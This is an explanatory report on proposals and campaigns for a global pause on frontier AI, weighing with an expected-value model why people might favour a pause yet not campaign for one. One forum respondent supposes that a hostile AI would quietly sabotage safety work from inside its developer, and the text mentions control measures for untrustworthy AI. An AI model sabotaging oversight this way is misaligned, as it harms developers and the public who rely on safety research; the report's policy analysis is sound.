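# Supporting a global AI pause and supporting a campaign for one

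## What a global AI pause would be, and who is asking for one

A global AI pause is a coordinated, verified halt to developing more capable frontier AI, binding on all the leading countries and companies. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The few firms that build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier companies. People who want a pause mostly fear superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at essentially every mental task, and think nobody yet knows how to control it. Someone supports a pause in principle if they think a well-implemented global pause would be better than the present course. Advocacy is organised effort to bring a pause about through campaigns, lobbying, protest and public calls to act now. Many people who work on AI risk support a pause in principle but don't advocate for one.

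### What a pause would limit

Most proposals would limit computing power, or compute. Training a model takes an enormous number of calculations on thousands of specialised chips, and more calculations have generally produced more capable models. In the draft text *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, compute covers the processing power and other electronic resources used to train, test and run AI. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Compute suits regulators because they can count it. Chips are also easier to track than ideas, because they are physical objects kept in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity. According to PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, nearly all training chips depend on three firms: Nvidia designs them, and TSMC produces them using machines from ASML.

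PauseAI (2024), a citizens' movement that began in 2023, proposed barring the training of any general-purpose model that has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable values that training sets), takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or is likely to exceed OpenAI's GPT-4 in capability, unless the developer can guarantee its safety. The proposal exempted narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. PauseAI (2025) replaced the comparison with GPT-4 with a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Frontier models passed that score long ago. Read literally, either version would now stop every new frontier training run that lacks such a safety guarantee.

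A compute limit also weakens with time, because better algorithms reduce the compute a model needs and cheaper chips make compute easier to get. PauseAI expects that someone will eventually be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. It therefore suggests considering limits on publishing training algorithms and on improving chips, which is a much larger request than its headline one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander guessed that even a total stop would delay AI by perhaps a few decades, after which governments would have to restrict ordinary computers or let development resume.

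Verification is how each party to a pause checks that the others are complying. PauseAI lists chip tracking, energy monitoring, inspections of data centres and chip factories, financial intelligence and incentives for whistleblowers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has drafted an international agreement that specifies who would do the checking. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, which approves challenge inspections after a suspected breach. The council acts by unanimous consent, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. A technical body under the council tracks chips, evaluates models and updates the FLOP thresholds. In an emergency, its director can change a key threshold alone, but only for thirty days.

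Much of the machinery needed for a global pause does not exist yet. Mark Brakel directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has organised several of the best-known public appeals on AI. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) asked governments to invest more in hardware verification to make possible a later deal that includes both China and the United States.

### How the proposals differ

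A global pause binds every leading country and company, while a unilateral pause is a halt by one company or country whether or not others follow. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* describes the choice as a tragedy of the commons, in which AI promises large benefits to whoever builds it but the risks fall on the whole world, so no country has much reason to stop alone. If one does, the first very powerful system may come from a less cooperative country. The exception is a halt by Nvidia, TSMC or ASML, whether voluntary or forced by a government, because the entire industry would then have to pause. PauseAI lists lobbying for such a halt as one of its two routes to a pause, along with a treaty.

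Some proposals are for an immediate halt, and others are for a conditional pause, which takes effect only when a stated trigger occurs, such as an action by rivals. The campaign Stop the AI Race, which marched through San Francisco in July 2026, wants the chief executive of every major AI company to commit publicly to pausing if every other major lab credibly does the same. A chief executive who makes this promise gives up little until the others make it too. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) writes that he joined because he found the campaign's demand so elegant, but would have stayed away from a march against AI in general.

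Danger may also trigger a pause. *New AI safety treaty paper out* outlines a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. Alexander described a related "surgical" pause, in which the leading developers wait until dangerous AI is close and then use their lead over rivals to do safety research. If China were two years behind, the West could stop for just under two years. Alexander also noted on Astral Codex Ten that nobody may know when the danger is near or how long the lead is.

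Campaigners differ on when a pause should end. In 2023 they asked for six months. PauseAI wants the halt to last until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. The charter of the movement's international body, PauseAI Global (2026), would instead end the pause once binding international safety standards are in place, and it denies that the movement wants to stop AI development permanently. These two end points could be years apart, since governments might agree on standards well before researchers solve the technical problem. PauseAI concedes that the problem may have no solution, in which case it would never allow the training. The protest group Stop AI already wants a permanent ban. In its self-description in *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*, it demands that the US government shut down OpenAI and permanently ban artificial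 general intelligence, AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can.

### The campaigns and their demands

Campaigns differ most in what they want halted. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, but the leading companies carried on. The signatories wanted rather different things. Later that year Alexander reviewed a debate about pausing among people worried about AI, and noted that the organisers could not find one participant to defend a six-month pause, although many had signed the letter. He called the letter a watered-down compromise. Most people thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big model anyway, and that chips would keep improving during a pause, so progress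 might resume with a jump.

PauseAI asks for much more. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, organisers da Rui and Fournes describe its public demand as a pause on advanced general-purpose AI development, eventually secured by a binding international treaty. They say openly that the pause is a means to an end, chosen because a movement needs one clear demand, and that they would back a better means if one emerged. The movement has spent under $600,000 since 2023 and has groups in more than 15 countries. Its largest protest, in London, drew 300 people.

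PauseAI has asked single countries to act alone. In its proposals of October 2024 and February 2025, it wrote that individual countries "can and should implement this measure right now", and singled out the United States, or California specifically, as home to nearly all the leading companies. It added in the same passage that nobody could expect a country or company to give up its competitive advantage for long while others kept training, which is why the pause has to be global. PauseAI (2026) repeated this argument for a global pause in the April 2026 version. Elsewhere it tells supporters not to expect a local pause at all, and da Rui and Fournes agree with the company leaders and policymakers who think a unilateral pause is not a long-term answer. A national pause would thus be a welcome start, but the movement is organised around the treaty.

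PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership. It reports 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 50 local groups in 25 states. It also advocates an international treaty, and a call for volunteers listed federal and state safeguards among its aims. More unusually, it expects to do most of its good by making safety measures milder than a treaty easier to pass. It hopes that asking plainly for a pause will shift the Overton window, the range of policies that people treat as thinkable. By this reasoning, a campaign can be worth running even if no pause ever follows.

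In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a new text with a different target. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. The page has collected more than 71,000 signatures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed Steve Bannon among the early signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates in the group, which it judged the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The organisers said they wanted to create common knowledge of this opposition, meaning that everyone knows of it and knows that others know. The statement sets no compute threshold and does not mention a treaty. A company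 could honour it and still train ever stronger models, as long as none of them counted as superintelligence.

Definitions of superintelligence differ. The preamble to the statement defines it as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar, two members of the US Congress, sets a much lower threshold. It includes any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill would also unilaterally pause advanced AI development in the United States until a new federal regulator is running and has clear rules in place, and would make it American policy to seek agreements against superintelligence everywhere else.

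The newest campaign aims to stop recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI does the work of building more capable AI. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, over 100 people rallied outside the company's San Francisco headquarters and police arrested about four, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). The protesters' concerns varied, and some came because they were worried about a possible AI bubble. On their page, Ban RSI's *Their IPO. Our lives*, the organisers demand that the next generation of AI systems not do AI research. They accept that AI already helps to build AI, and quote Anthropic's prospectus: "Each version of a Claude model assists in building the next." They therefore want to stop any system more capable than today's from working on its successor. Raemon (2026), in *Attending the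 Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, described the main request as a government ban, a voluntary stop by the companies, or both.

Ban RSI calls for a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), which its organisers acknowledge is not a global pause. They write that the ban would leave the current rate of progress alone and only keep it from getting faster. They would prefer a full, coordinated pause now, but the ban is an easier first step. They want Anthropic to announce a plan to refrain from RSI, then urge other companies to follow or lobby for a law. Ban RSI answers the question about China by saying that someone has to go first, because everyone loses if each party waits for the rest.

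### The position in December 2026

No binding pause on frontier AI existed in December 2026, though talk of slowing down had become respectable. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported in September that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI supported a coordinated slowdown, while those of Meta and Nvidia rejected it. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that "pacing" did not mean stopping. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter on pacing, but the Center for American Progress noted that it left the mechanisms undefined. Also in September, more than 27 heads of state and government called for AI to remain under human control. *Statement on RSI 2026* (CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, 2026) welcomed that call and asked governments for a common, independently verified threshold on self-improvement, because companies currently set, measure and judge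 their own limits.

The campaigns for a pause are still small. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the crowd at a March 2026 protest in San Francisco somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. Low turnout is weak evidence of low support, because most people never march for most of what they believe. It is harder to explain why people who think about AI risk for a living hold back from campaigning. Da Rui and Fournes describe it as a somewhat common view in the AI safety community that a popular movement is not clearly useful, or does less good than other work. Many who hold that view would still be glad to see governments agree on a well-designed global pause tomorrow.

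## Why someone can favour a pause and oppose campaigning for it

Someone can want a global AI pause and oppose a campaign for one without contradicting themselves, because a campaign does not by itself produce a pause. It changes the odds of several outcomes, some of which may be worse than having no pause, and it uses time and money that its supporters could spend on something else. Whether opposing the campaign is right depends on estimates of these effects and of the alternatives, which people in this debate rarely write down.

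### What a campaign is worth

Suppose there are only three possible outcomes: a good pause, a bad pause or no pause. A good pause is global, verified and enforced. A bad one might bind only the most careful companies and let everyone else catch up. Let the value of no pause be zero, the value of a good pause be G, and the value of a bad pause be B, which is probably negative. A campaign changes the probabilities of a good pause and a bad pause by Δg and Δb respectively.

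The campaign can also matter if no pause comes, which happens with probability q. The world then relies on a fallback plan, meaning whatever safety-minded people would do to reduce risk without a pause, such as technical research and ordinary regulation. F is the amount by which the campaign improves or damages that plan. C is the value of the best other use of the same effort. Measured against a world with no pause, the campaign is worth:

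Δg·G + Δb·B + q·F − C

The formula comes from comparing expected values with and without the campaign. An expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If the chances of a good and a bad pause without the campaign are g and b, the expected value without it is g·G + b·B. With the campaign, it is (g + Δg)·G + (b + Δb)·B + q·F. Subtracting the first from the second leaves the campaign's effect, Δg·G + Δb·B + q·F, and the formula then subtracts C.

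Because g drops out, the fact that a pause is unlikely is not in itself an objection to campaigning for one. The value of campaigning depends on its marginal effect, the change that one more unit of effort makes. Raising the chance of a good pause from 1% to 2% is worth the same as raising it from 50% to 51%. If governments were going to agree to a pause anyway after a serious accident, a pause could be likely and a campaign for it pointless.

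Someone who supports a pause in principle thinks that G is positive, but to support the campaign they must also think that the whole sum is positive. G appears in only one of the four terms, and it adds to the sum only in proportion to Δg.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Two campaigns would each raise the chance of a good pause by 0.2 percentage points. The blunt campaign would also raise the chance of a bad pause by 0.3 points, and the careful one by only 0.1. A good pause is worth 100 and a bad one −40. The chance of no pause is 90%. Either campaign would reduce the value of the fallback plan by 0.05, and the same effort would produce 0.1 of value elsewhere.

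| Term | Blunt campaign | Careful campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Δg·G | 0.002 × 100 = +0.200 | 0.002 × 100 = +0.200 |
| Δb·B | 0.003 × −40 = −0.120 | 0.001 × −40 = −0.040 |
| q·F | 0.9 × −0.05 = −0.045 | 0.9 × −0.05 = −0.045 |
| −C | −0.100 | −0.100 |
| Total | −0.065 | +0.015 |

Anyone who accepts these numbers thinks a good pause would be excellent, but should still decline to join the blunt campaign. The campaign's first three terms add up to +0.035, so it leaves the world slightly better off than if its staff did nothing. The only reason not to join is that the same people could do more good elsewhere. "I have better things to do" is therefore a much weaker claim than "you should stop", which requires that sum to be negative. People who discuss pause campaigns often confuse the two claims.

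The totals are also very sensitive to Δb. With everything else fixed, the campaign breaks even when Δb is about 0.0014. Two people could agree on every other number and still disagree about the campaign because one thinks it adds one chance in a thousand of a bad pause and the other thinks it adds three. Nobody could measure that difference, so strong confidence either way should probably rest on something other than fine estimates, such as a belief that a bad pause would be harmless or that a campaign can't move governments at all.

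C varies from person to person and from action to action. Signing a statement changes the odds far less than a year of organising, but it takes only a few minutes, so a signer can more or less ignore C. An engineer thinking of leaving a safety team to organise protests has to take C into account.

Real pauses vary by degree, and people disagree about which ones are good. Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%. He also thought that a world that never got AI would more likely than not end in death or social collapse within a century. He was therefore open to short, carefully tailored pauses but wary of long ones. He might count a decades-long halt under B, while another supporter would count it under G.

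### Where each objection enters the sum

People who object that a pause is politically out of reach are claiming that Δg is close to zero, meaning that no realistic campaign would noticeably change the odds. Setting Δg to zero lowers the careful campaign's value from +0.015 to −0.185. The objection doesn't change G, so people can make it and still agree that a pause would be very good.

Warnings about a badly designed pause concern Δb and B. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, wrote in *We're not ready* (2023) that the world would pause now if it were all up to him, but that he was less certain a "partial pause" would be good. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*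 (2023) that if the West stopped its large training runs while chip makers carried on, development might move to laxer jurisdictions, and the West might later catch up very fast on the better hardware. Christiano called the overall effect on catastrophic risk ambiguous, which would put B around zero. PauseAI wants a treaty but has also urged individual countries to act immediately, so it presumably thinks B is positive for at least some partial pauses, which would make Δb·B a point in the campaign's favour.

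Backlash is a reaction to advocacy that makes its goal, or related goals, harder to reach. It can make Δg negative if politicians come to associate a pause with people they dislike. It can also lower F if those politicians stop listening to milder safety proposals. This second effect deserves more attention than it usually gets because, in the example, F counts at nine-tenths of its full value, since a pause probably won't happen, while G counts at two-thousandths. Slight damage to the fallback plan can therefore cancel a real gain in the chance of a pause. Small benefits to the fallback plan count just as heavily, and some campaigners rely on them. PauseAI US, for example, expects to do most of its good by making milder measures easier to pass.

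A campaign can also push regulation in the right direction but too far. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, argues that societies tend to over-regulate new technologies and that the response to AI will be quite strong even without activists. He struggles to name a single technology that is clearly under-regulated today. On this view, his own advocacy would probably push the rules further past the best level. Someone who accepts this argument might still want a good deal of regulation but think that other people are already pushing hard enough for it. The argument depends on how strong the response would be without activists, and no government had imposed a binding pause on frontier AI by December 2026.

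The objection that it is too early to ask for a pause affects several terms, because the value of a pause depends on its date. Tom Davidson, who works on AI forecasting, thinks a pause could plausibly do ten times more good once AI is capable enough to help solve the problems the pause is meant to address. He would prefer an international pause in two years to one now. He also takes seriously the worry that quibbling over dates could reduce the chance of getting any pause. On his view, asking for a later pause might raise G but lower Δg.

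The objection that effort is better spent on other plans is about C, and someone can make it without claiming that campaigning does harm. Campaigners sometimes answer all of these objections by saying that withholding support makes a pause less likely. They are then saying that the critics have underestimated Δg, partly because the critics' own silence keeps it low.

### Four combinations of views

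If the judgements about a pause and about a campaign for one are separate, people can take four positions. Three of these positions clearly have supporters, and some people have at least come close to the fourth.

Holly Elmore favours both a pause and a campaign for one. In the 2023 debate on pausing that Astral Codex Ten reviewed, she argued that supporters should be much more willing to take their case to the public. Effective altruists, who try to find the most useful ways of doing good and include many people in AI safety, had long worked with companies and regulators but had less confidence in protests and advertising. Elmore thought they were neglecting an obvious resource, since the public in most Western countries disliked AI and wanted to stop it. Her argument is mostly about Δg. She was already leading protests at Meta's San Francisco office.

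Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, rejected both in the same debate. She distinguished the ideal pause from the one real governments would probably adopt. She expected the realistic pause to drive research underground and send the least cautious researchers to countries that had not paused. She didn't want the ideal pause either, because she thought most treaties of this sort fail and one strong enough to succeed would involve some degree of global tyranny. Alexander found the fear of tyranny silly, since treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or because they don't work. But for someone who holds Belrose's view, G and B are both negative, and a better-run campaign would make things worse.

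Karnofsky favours a pause but not a campaign for an immediate one, because he can't choose which pause the campaign would produce. Someone with this doubt should be more nervous about a campaign with a good chance of changing policy than about one that would achieve nothing, because the new policy might be the wrong one.

The signatories of the 2023 open letter who would not defend its six-month pause came close to rejecting a pause while backing the campaign for it. According to Alexander, they signed to show support for one of the positions that the letter compromised between. They disliked the policy as written but liked what the appeal might do. Most of them probably wanted some other pause, so they are not a clear example of people who think every pause is bad. The sum can still favour a campaign for people who do think so. If a good pause were worth −10 instead of 100, and the careful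 campaign improved the fallback plan by 0.3 instead of damaging it, the total would be +0.11, with F as the only source of the gain.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, also values campaigns for their side effects, although he doesn't oppose pausing. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), he called pause advocacy great because it builds public support for regulation aimed at threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, but he complained that the advocacy lacked a coherent policy position. He preferred to pursue a pause through AI companies' safety policies, and disclosed that he had helped draft Anthropic's.

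People with the same values can end up in different groups. David Manheim, who took part in the same debate, wrote afterwards that Belrose had convinced him that the vast majority of the disagreements were about predictions. In his account, people opposed pausing if they expected success with alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what its makers intend. He thought most of those who expected alignment to go badly would be open to evidence that particular systems were safe. His account fits the disagreement about G better than the disagreement about campaigns, which also depends on predictions about politicians and voters that evidence about AI systems won't settle.

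### The 2023 exchange under Christiano's post

The clearest public argument about whether people should say what they believe about a pause took place in the comments on Christiano's post about responsible scaling policies. Under such a policy, a company states publicly which dangerous capabilities would require it to pause development until it had matching protections. Christiano had been promoting the idea and helping to refine it. He wrote that pausing immediately would be the safest action in an ideal world. He thought that if the world were united around reducing catastrophic risk, a global, long-lasting and enforced pause that also covered some kinds of hardware would reduce that risk significantly more than company policies could.

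Christiano did not campaign for that pause. He thought it would have major downsides and that governments were unlikely to adopt it without much clearer evidence of serious risk, so he didn't want it to be "the only option on the table." He estimated that very good scaling policies might cut the risk about tenfold. In the comments, he explained that this figure assumed international regulation, which would still take significantly less political will than a global moratorium now. Political will here means the readiness of governments, companies and publics to accept a policy's burdens. If Christiano is right, scaling policies could supply most of the benefit of a pause. That shrinks G, the gap between a good pause and no pause, and raises C for anyone who could work on scaling policies instead.

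Another commenter found the tenfold figure wild, and forecast that even a strong international treaty would only reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe from about 60% to about 50%. The commenter withdrew that estimate in an edit dated March 2026. Even people who take the risk very seriously can be quite unsure how large G is.

The argument about speaking out began when a reader said that Christiano's remark about a global pause "really needs to be shouted from the rooftops." Otherwise, the reader argued, the public would hear "responsible scaling policy" and conclude that pressing on with AI was perfectly safe. The reader thought companies were in fact taking huge risks because politicians couldn't be bothered to coordinate.

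A commenter disagreed, writing that people should shout that the risk is real, but not that a sufficiently good pause would solve it, even though Christiano was right that it would. The commenter thought many causes had suffered from purity tests that force scientists to endorse the most extreme policy because it would work if someone could enact it with a magic button. For example, the commenter believed that ending capitalism would solve climate change, but that the climate cause would gain nothing if every climate scientist had to say so. The commenter thought this would hold even if climate change were dangerous enough to justify sacrificing the whole economy, because other approaches are much more effective than starting a communist revolution.

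The first reply was that someone who says "if this happened, it would solve the problem" is not endorsing a policy. An expert can say that a pause would work and also that some other policy has the best chance in practice. The reply also included three objections to the climate analogy. First, it isn't clear that ending capitalism would solve climate change, because much depends on what replaces it. Second, a revolution would impose a radical disruption on society, whereas a pause would refrain from one. Third, even a successful revolution would not be the most effective answer to climate change, while a successful pause would, as the commenter admitted, deal with the risk from AI.

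The last of these faults seems the most serious. The analogy pairs a bad idea with a bad slogan, so readers can't easily tell which would hurt the climate cause, but both sides agreed that a pause was a good idea. The commenter also claimed that purity tests had historically hurt many causes, but gave only a hypothetical example. Nobody in the exchange disputed the remaining point, that a true statement can have bad effects, and the reply conceded that stating both views might not be the best communication strategy.

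The next objection was that the general public is notoriously bad at taking in this much nuance. Joe Collman responded with a narrower proposal. (A reader's comment under *AI #35*, an October 2023 issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, identifies him.) He was happy to leave a pause out of slogans, but he wanted every detailed policy document, including scaling policies and regulatory proposals, to say that experts think a pause would be ideal and that the only reasons against it concern whether the right form is achievable. He thought everyone with significant influence should know this, and doubted that it would become common knowledge otherwise. His proposal largely met the worry about nuance, since the staff who read regulatory proposals can follow a conditional sentence. However, a journalist or an opponent might still quote only half of it.

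Another participant then tried to clarify what campaigners were asking for. Someone might think a pause would be a great policy, better than the one they are promoting, but decline to support it because it is unlikely. Someone else might decline because they think governments would carry it out badly and leave the world worse off. According to this participant, PauseAI and the well-known pause supporters Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object only when people stay silent because a pause is unlikely, and aren't asking people to endorse a policy those people expect to do harm.

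In the sum, "unlikely" refers to a small Δg, and "would be done badly" refers to Δb·B. A small Δg gives someone a reason to spend their working life on something else, but only a weak reason to refuse a one-sentence statement that takes almost no effort. Someone who fears a bad pause has a reason to be careful even with the statement, because it might help bring one about. The two reasons can be hard to separate in practice. Christiano expected a global pause to be unlikely and a pause confined to the West to have doubtful effects, and many people who say "unrealistic" may mean that the kind of pause that could realistically happen would be harmful.

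The reader who commented under *AI #35* suggested that people in this position say, "I would support X if we got sufficient evidence that this was feasible." The same reader had often heard from people in AI governance that pragmatists privately supported strong regulation and would say so when the time was right, but had come to think this was wrong or at least oversold. If the reader is right, some of these pragmatists were silent because they did not support strong rules, and no wording would have led them to voice support.

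### The policy, the campaign and the organisation

Supporting a campaign still doesn't commit anyone to a particular group. In 2025 a computer science student asked an online forum why so many people in AI safety wanted to slow AI down but did not tell others to support PauseAI. The student thought that either everyone who broadly favoured slowing down should support PauseAI in public, or PauseAI should change until they could. The student added that even someone with a cleverer plan should be able to show that it was better than pausing. About a dozen people answered. They chose to reply and were all on one forum, so their answers show the range of reasons but not how common each one is.

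One respondent rejected the policy as neither viable nor helpful. A global treaty would require the Trump administration to organise a halt to the only technology in which America had a clear economic lead. If governments paused only private companies, the respondent expected military AI to reach the frontier in about three years. Any further pause would then need a treaty against secret weapons research.

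More of the answers were about campaigning. One person thought that AI safety had very little political capital, and that calling for a pause that wasn't going to happen made it easy for people to ignore everything else the speaker said. They thought it would take less political capital to persuade companies to adopt control measures, which limit the damage an untrustworthy AI can do. Another warned that anyone who asks for a pause and is refused can't then ask for anything else. A third was glad that some people kept campaigning in case a disaster changed the politics, but thought it wasteful for others to join them now. A fourth thought that PauseAI did more good than harm, though far less good than its supporters believed. This respondent doubted that there would be many visible accidents to win governments over, because a hostile AI would do better to sabotage safety work quietly from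 inside its developer. This matches the blunt campaign in the example, which is positive before C and negative after it.

The remaining objections were to PauseAI itself. One respondent thought that its proposed limits would catch systems that even many pessimists considered almost free of risk, and that milder limits might pass. Another said that many safety researchers understood PauseAI to be demanding that the relatively responsible companies pause alone, which they did not want. Some people might not trust the movement, or might want to make their own points without endorsing all its demands. One answer was that "pausing AI" will always be more popular than PauseAI, because any group that acts has to choose a strategy and a tone, and each choice drives away some people who agree with the goal.

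That answer seems right, and it weakens the student's second option. If PauseAI softened its thresholds, it could win over the respondent who found them too strict, but it might lose members who joined because it was strict. The wording of a request can also matter a lot, since the marcher who liked the Stop the AI Race demand in July 2026 would have avoided a march against AI in general. People who like the policy but dislike the group can sign a statement or join a different campaign. Someone who thinks every campaign will use up political capital has no such option, and changing PauseAI's leadership or slogans wouldn't help.

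One reason given in the thread, embarrassment, fits none of these headings. A respondent admitted to feeling silly about supporting the movement, since machine learning research and long policy reports feel high-status and public protests feel low-status. This person supported PauseAI US anyway, had defended it in public, and suspected that plenty of others felt the same embarrassment. Embarrassment is unpleasant for the speaker but has no bearing on whether the campaign would do good. It could still make the other objections look stronger than they are, because it is more comfortable to say that a campaign would use up political capital than to admit to feeling foolish holding a sign.

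## The objection that a pause is politically out of reach

Many people who would welcome a global pause don't campaign for one because they think governments will never agree to it. In terms of the sum above, they think Δg, a campaign's effect on the chance of a good pause, is close to zero.

### Why governments might refuse

The United States and China would both have to halt work they see as a source of wealth and military strength. Each would need to believe that the other had stopped. They would have to keep to the deal for years, through changes of leadership, while better algorithms and cheaper chips made it easier to break. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported one expert's view that slowing the race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

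Neel Nanda, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, made the objection in 2025 in reply to a post urging staff at frontier companies to speak out for a ban. He granted that a ban might seem "nice in theory" but did not think it "remotely politically tractable". Even if some key players supported it, he expected governments with realistic levels of competence to implement it badly. If he campaigned publicly for any policy, he would choose one more likely to happen. He also doubted that alignment was hard enough to doom every plan based on current methods.

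Only the remark about tractability concerns Δg. Even if Nanda believed that a treaty had a real chance, he could still withhold his support because he expected a badly designed pause or thought other policies would do more good. He works for a company whose AI development a pause would stop, and he asked readers to consider that he might simply disagree with them before concluding that his job had corrupted him.

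The respondent in the 2025 forum thread who called a pause unviable made a more specific objection, citing America's economic lead and the appeal of secret military research. The respondent noted that governments already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on military projects they mostly don't disclose. Another participant said they would be overjoyed to see AI research go underground, because each breakthrough depends on the one before, and small teams that can't share results would advance far more slowly than today's open community. Secrecy may slow research, but it doesn't make a government any more likely to stop its own military researchers.

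Later in the thread the respondent conceded that there was a decent chance that a treaty would be enforceable and that China and France would sign it if the United States was interested. On this view, the main political obstacle was the US government. The respondent still worried about secret development, because they suspected that AI is hard to hide only while it needs huge clusters of chips.

### Four steps and the chance of completing them all

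A global pause depends on at least four things: American political will, Chinese political will, verification and durability. American will looked weak in October 2026, when *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that President Trump opposed slowing AI down because he feared China would gain an advantage. But the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had already publicly supported a coordinated slowdown, so the industry would not be united against a pause.

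There is less evidence about China. In a 2023 survey of 566 researchers there, 247 of whom worked on AI, about 27% supported a pause of at least six months. Some of the others wanted the benefits of large models, and some thought a pause was unrealistic. More than 90% wanted a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance. The survey is old, and researchers don't set Chinese policy. China does have one motive to agree, since it is behind on advanced chips and could use a pause to catch up. That gives the United States a reason to refuse unless the pause also covers chip making, which would require a much broader agreement.

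Verification is partly a technical problem, made easier by the fact that large data centres are hard to hide, but it is also a political one. One sceptic put the odds of the US military voluntarily admitting Chinese inspectors at very close to zero, and suspected that both governments would negotiate weak monitoring so that they could cheat. Another questioned whether a deal would last, and imagined China complying for several years while it built chip factories, then breaking the deal once the American lead had gone.

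Multiplying the chances of these four steps is valid only if each is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have already happened. Someone who gives each step a 20% chance would get 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 0.16%, which seems low enough to dismiss a pause. But people rarely estimate the chance of each step given the earlier ones. They tend to picture today's Chinese government and ask whether it would sign a treaty, when they should picture that government in a world where Washington already wants one. Something must have changed Washington's mind, and if it was a frightening accident, Beijing probably noticed it too.

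The difference can be large. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a crisis that alarms everyone, and each step has a 70% chance of success in a crisis and a 7.5% chance without one. The average chance of each step is still 20%, since 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.075 = 0.2. But the chance of all four is 0.2 × 0.7⁴ + 0.8 × 0.075⁴, or about 4.8%, which is thirty times the first answer.

| | Steps independent | Steps linked by a crisis |
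|---|---|---|
| Average chance of each step | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of all four | 0.16% | 4.8% |
| Gain if American will rises by 5 points | 0.04 points | 0.34 points |

These numbers are invented, and steps can also work against each other. If China most wants a pause when it is behind and the United States most wants one when it has lost its lead, the two may never want one at the same time, and multiplying the probabilities will give too high an answer. The number of steps is also somewhat arbitrary, and anyone can push the total below 1% by naming seven and giving each a 50% chance. A single chain also leaves out other routes to a pause, such as the halt by Nvidia, TSMC or ASML that PauseAI lobbies for.

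A low overall chance of a good pause doesn't settle whether to campaign, because that depends on how much the campaign would raise the chance. The low chance still matters, because a campaign in America works mainly on American will, and any gain there achieves nothing if Beijing refuses or the inspections fail. The bottom row of the table therefore shows a five-point rise in American will multiplied by the chance of the other three steps. The careful campaign described earlier is justified if it raises the chance of a good pause by more than about 0.185 percentage points. Two people who both give every step a 20% chance can disagree about whether it does. One who treats the steps as independent calculates a rise of 0.04 points and should not join, while one who links them calculates 0.34 points and should.

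Nearly all of that 0.34 comes from the crisis, so on these numbers a campaign that would have no influence in a crisis is worth almost nothing. Raising American will by five points is also a lot to expect of such a small movement. If the campaign raised it by only one point, the gain would be about 0.07 points, and even the person who links the steps should decline. The feasibility objection therefore survives the point about correlation, but only as the narrower claim that campaigners can't shift Washington enough to matter, even when events are in their favor.

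### Industries that lost to public opposition

Campaigners reply that people who call a pause impossible are more confident than their evidence allows. Nobody has tried and failed to negotiate one, and governments have sometimes turned against large industries quickly.

Their best example is German nuclear power. In autumn 2010 the German government extended the working lives of its reactors, and predicting a complete shutdown would have sounded unrealistic. In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan. Arlt and Wolling, who compared German media coverage and public opinion before and after the accident, found that opposition to nuclear power rose from 31% to 73% within about a year. The government reversed its policy, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Nuclear power had once supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity, and estimates of the cost of the phase-out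 range from €18 billion to €250 billion.

Genetically modified (GM) food in Europe is the other common example. Opposition grew in nearly every EU country in the 1990s, during a run of scandals unrelated to GM crops. Mad cow disease spread to people, asbestos caused problems at a major French university, and dioxin turned up in Belgian chicken feed. Europeans lost trust in how their governments handled health risks, and this made them more opposed to GM food. If AI is similar, the event that turns the public against it might not involve a dangerous AI.

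Both cases are good evidence that a democratic government can change its mind quickly and at great expense. They are much weaker evidence about a global pause, because neither needed another country's agreement. In this report's terms, Germany's decision was closer to a unilateral pause. Germans who wanted their reactors closed got their wish even though France kept its own running, and Europeans could avoid GM food while Americans ate it. A country that stops developing AI is still exposed to whatever other countries build, which is why campaigners want a treaty.

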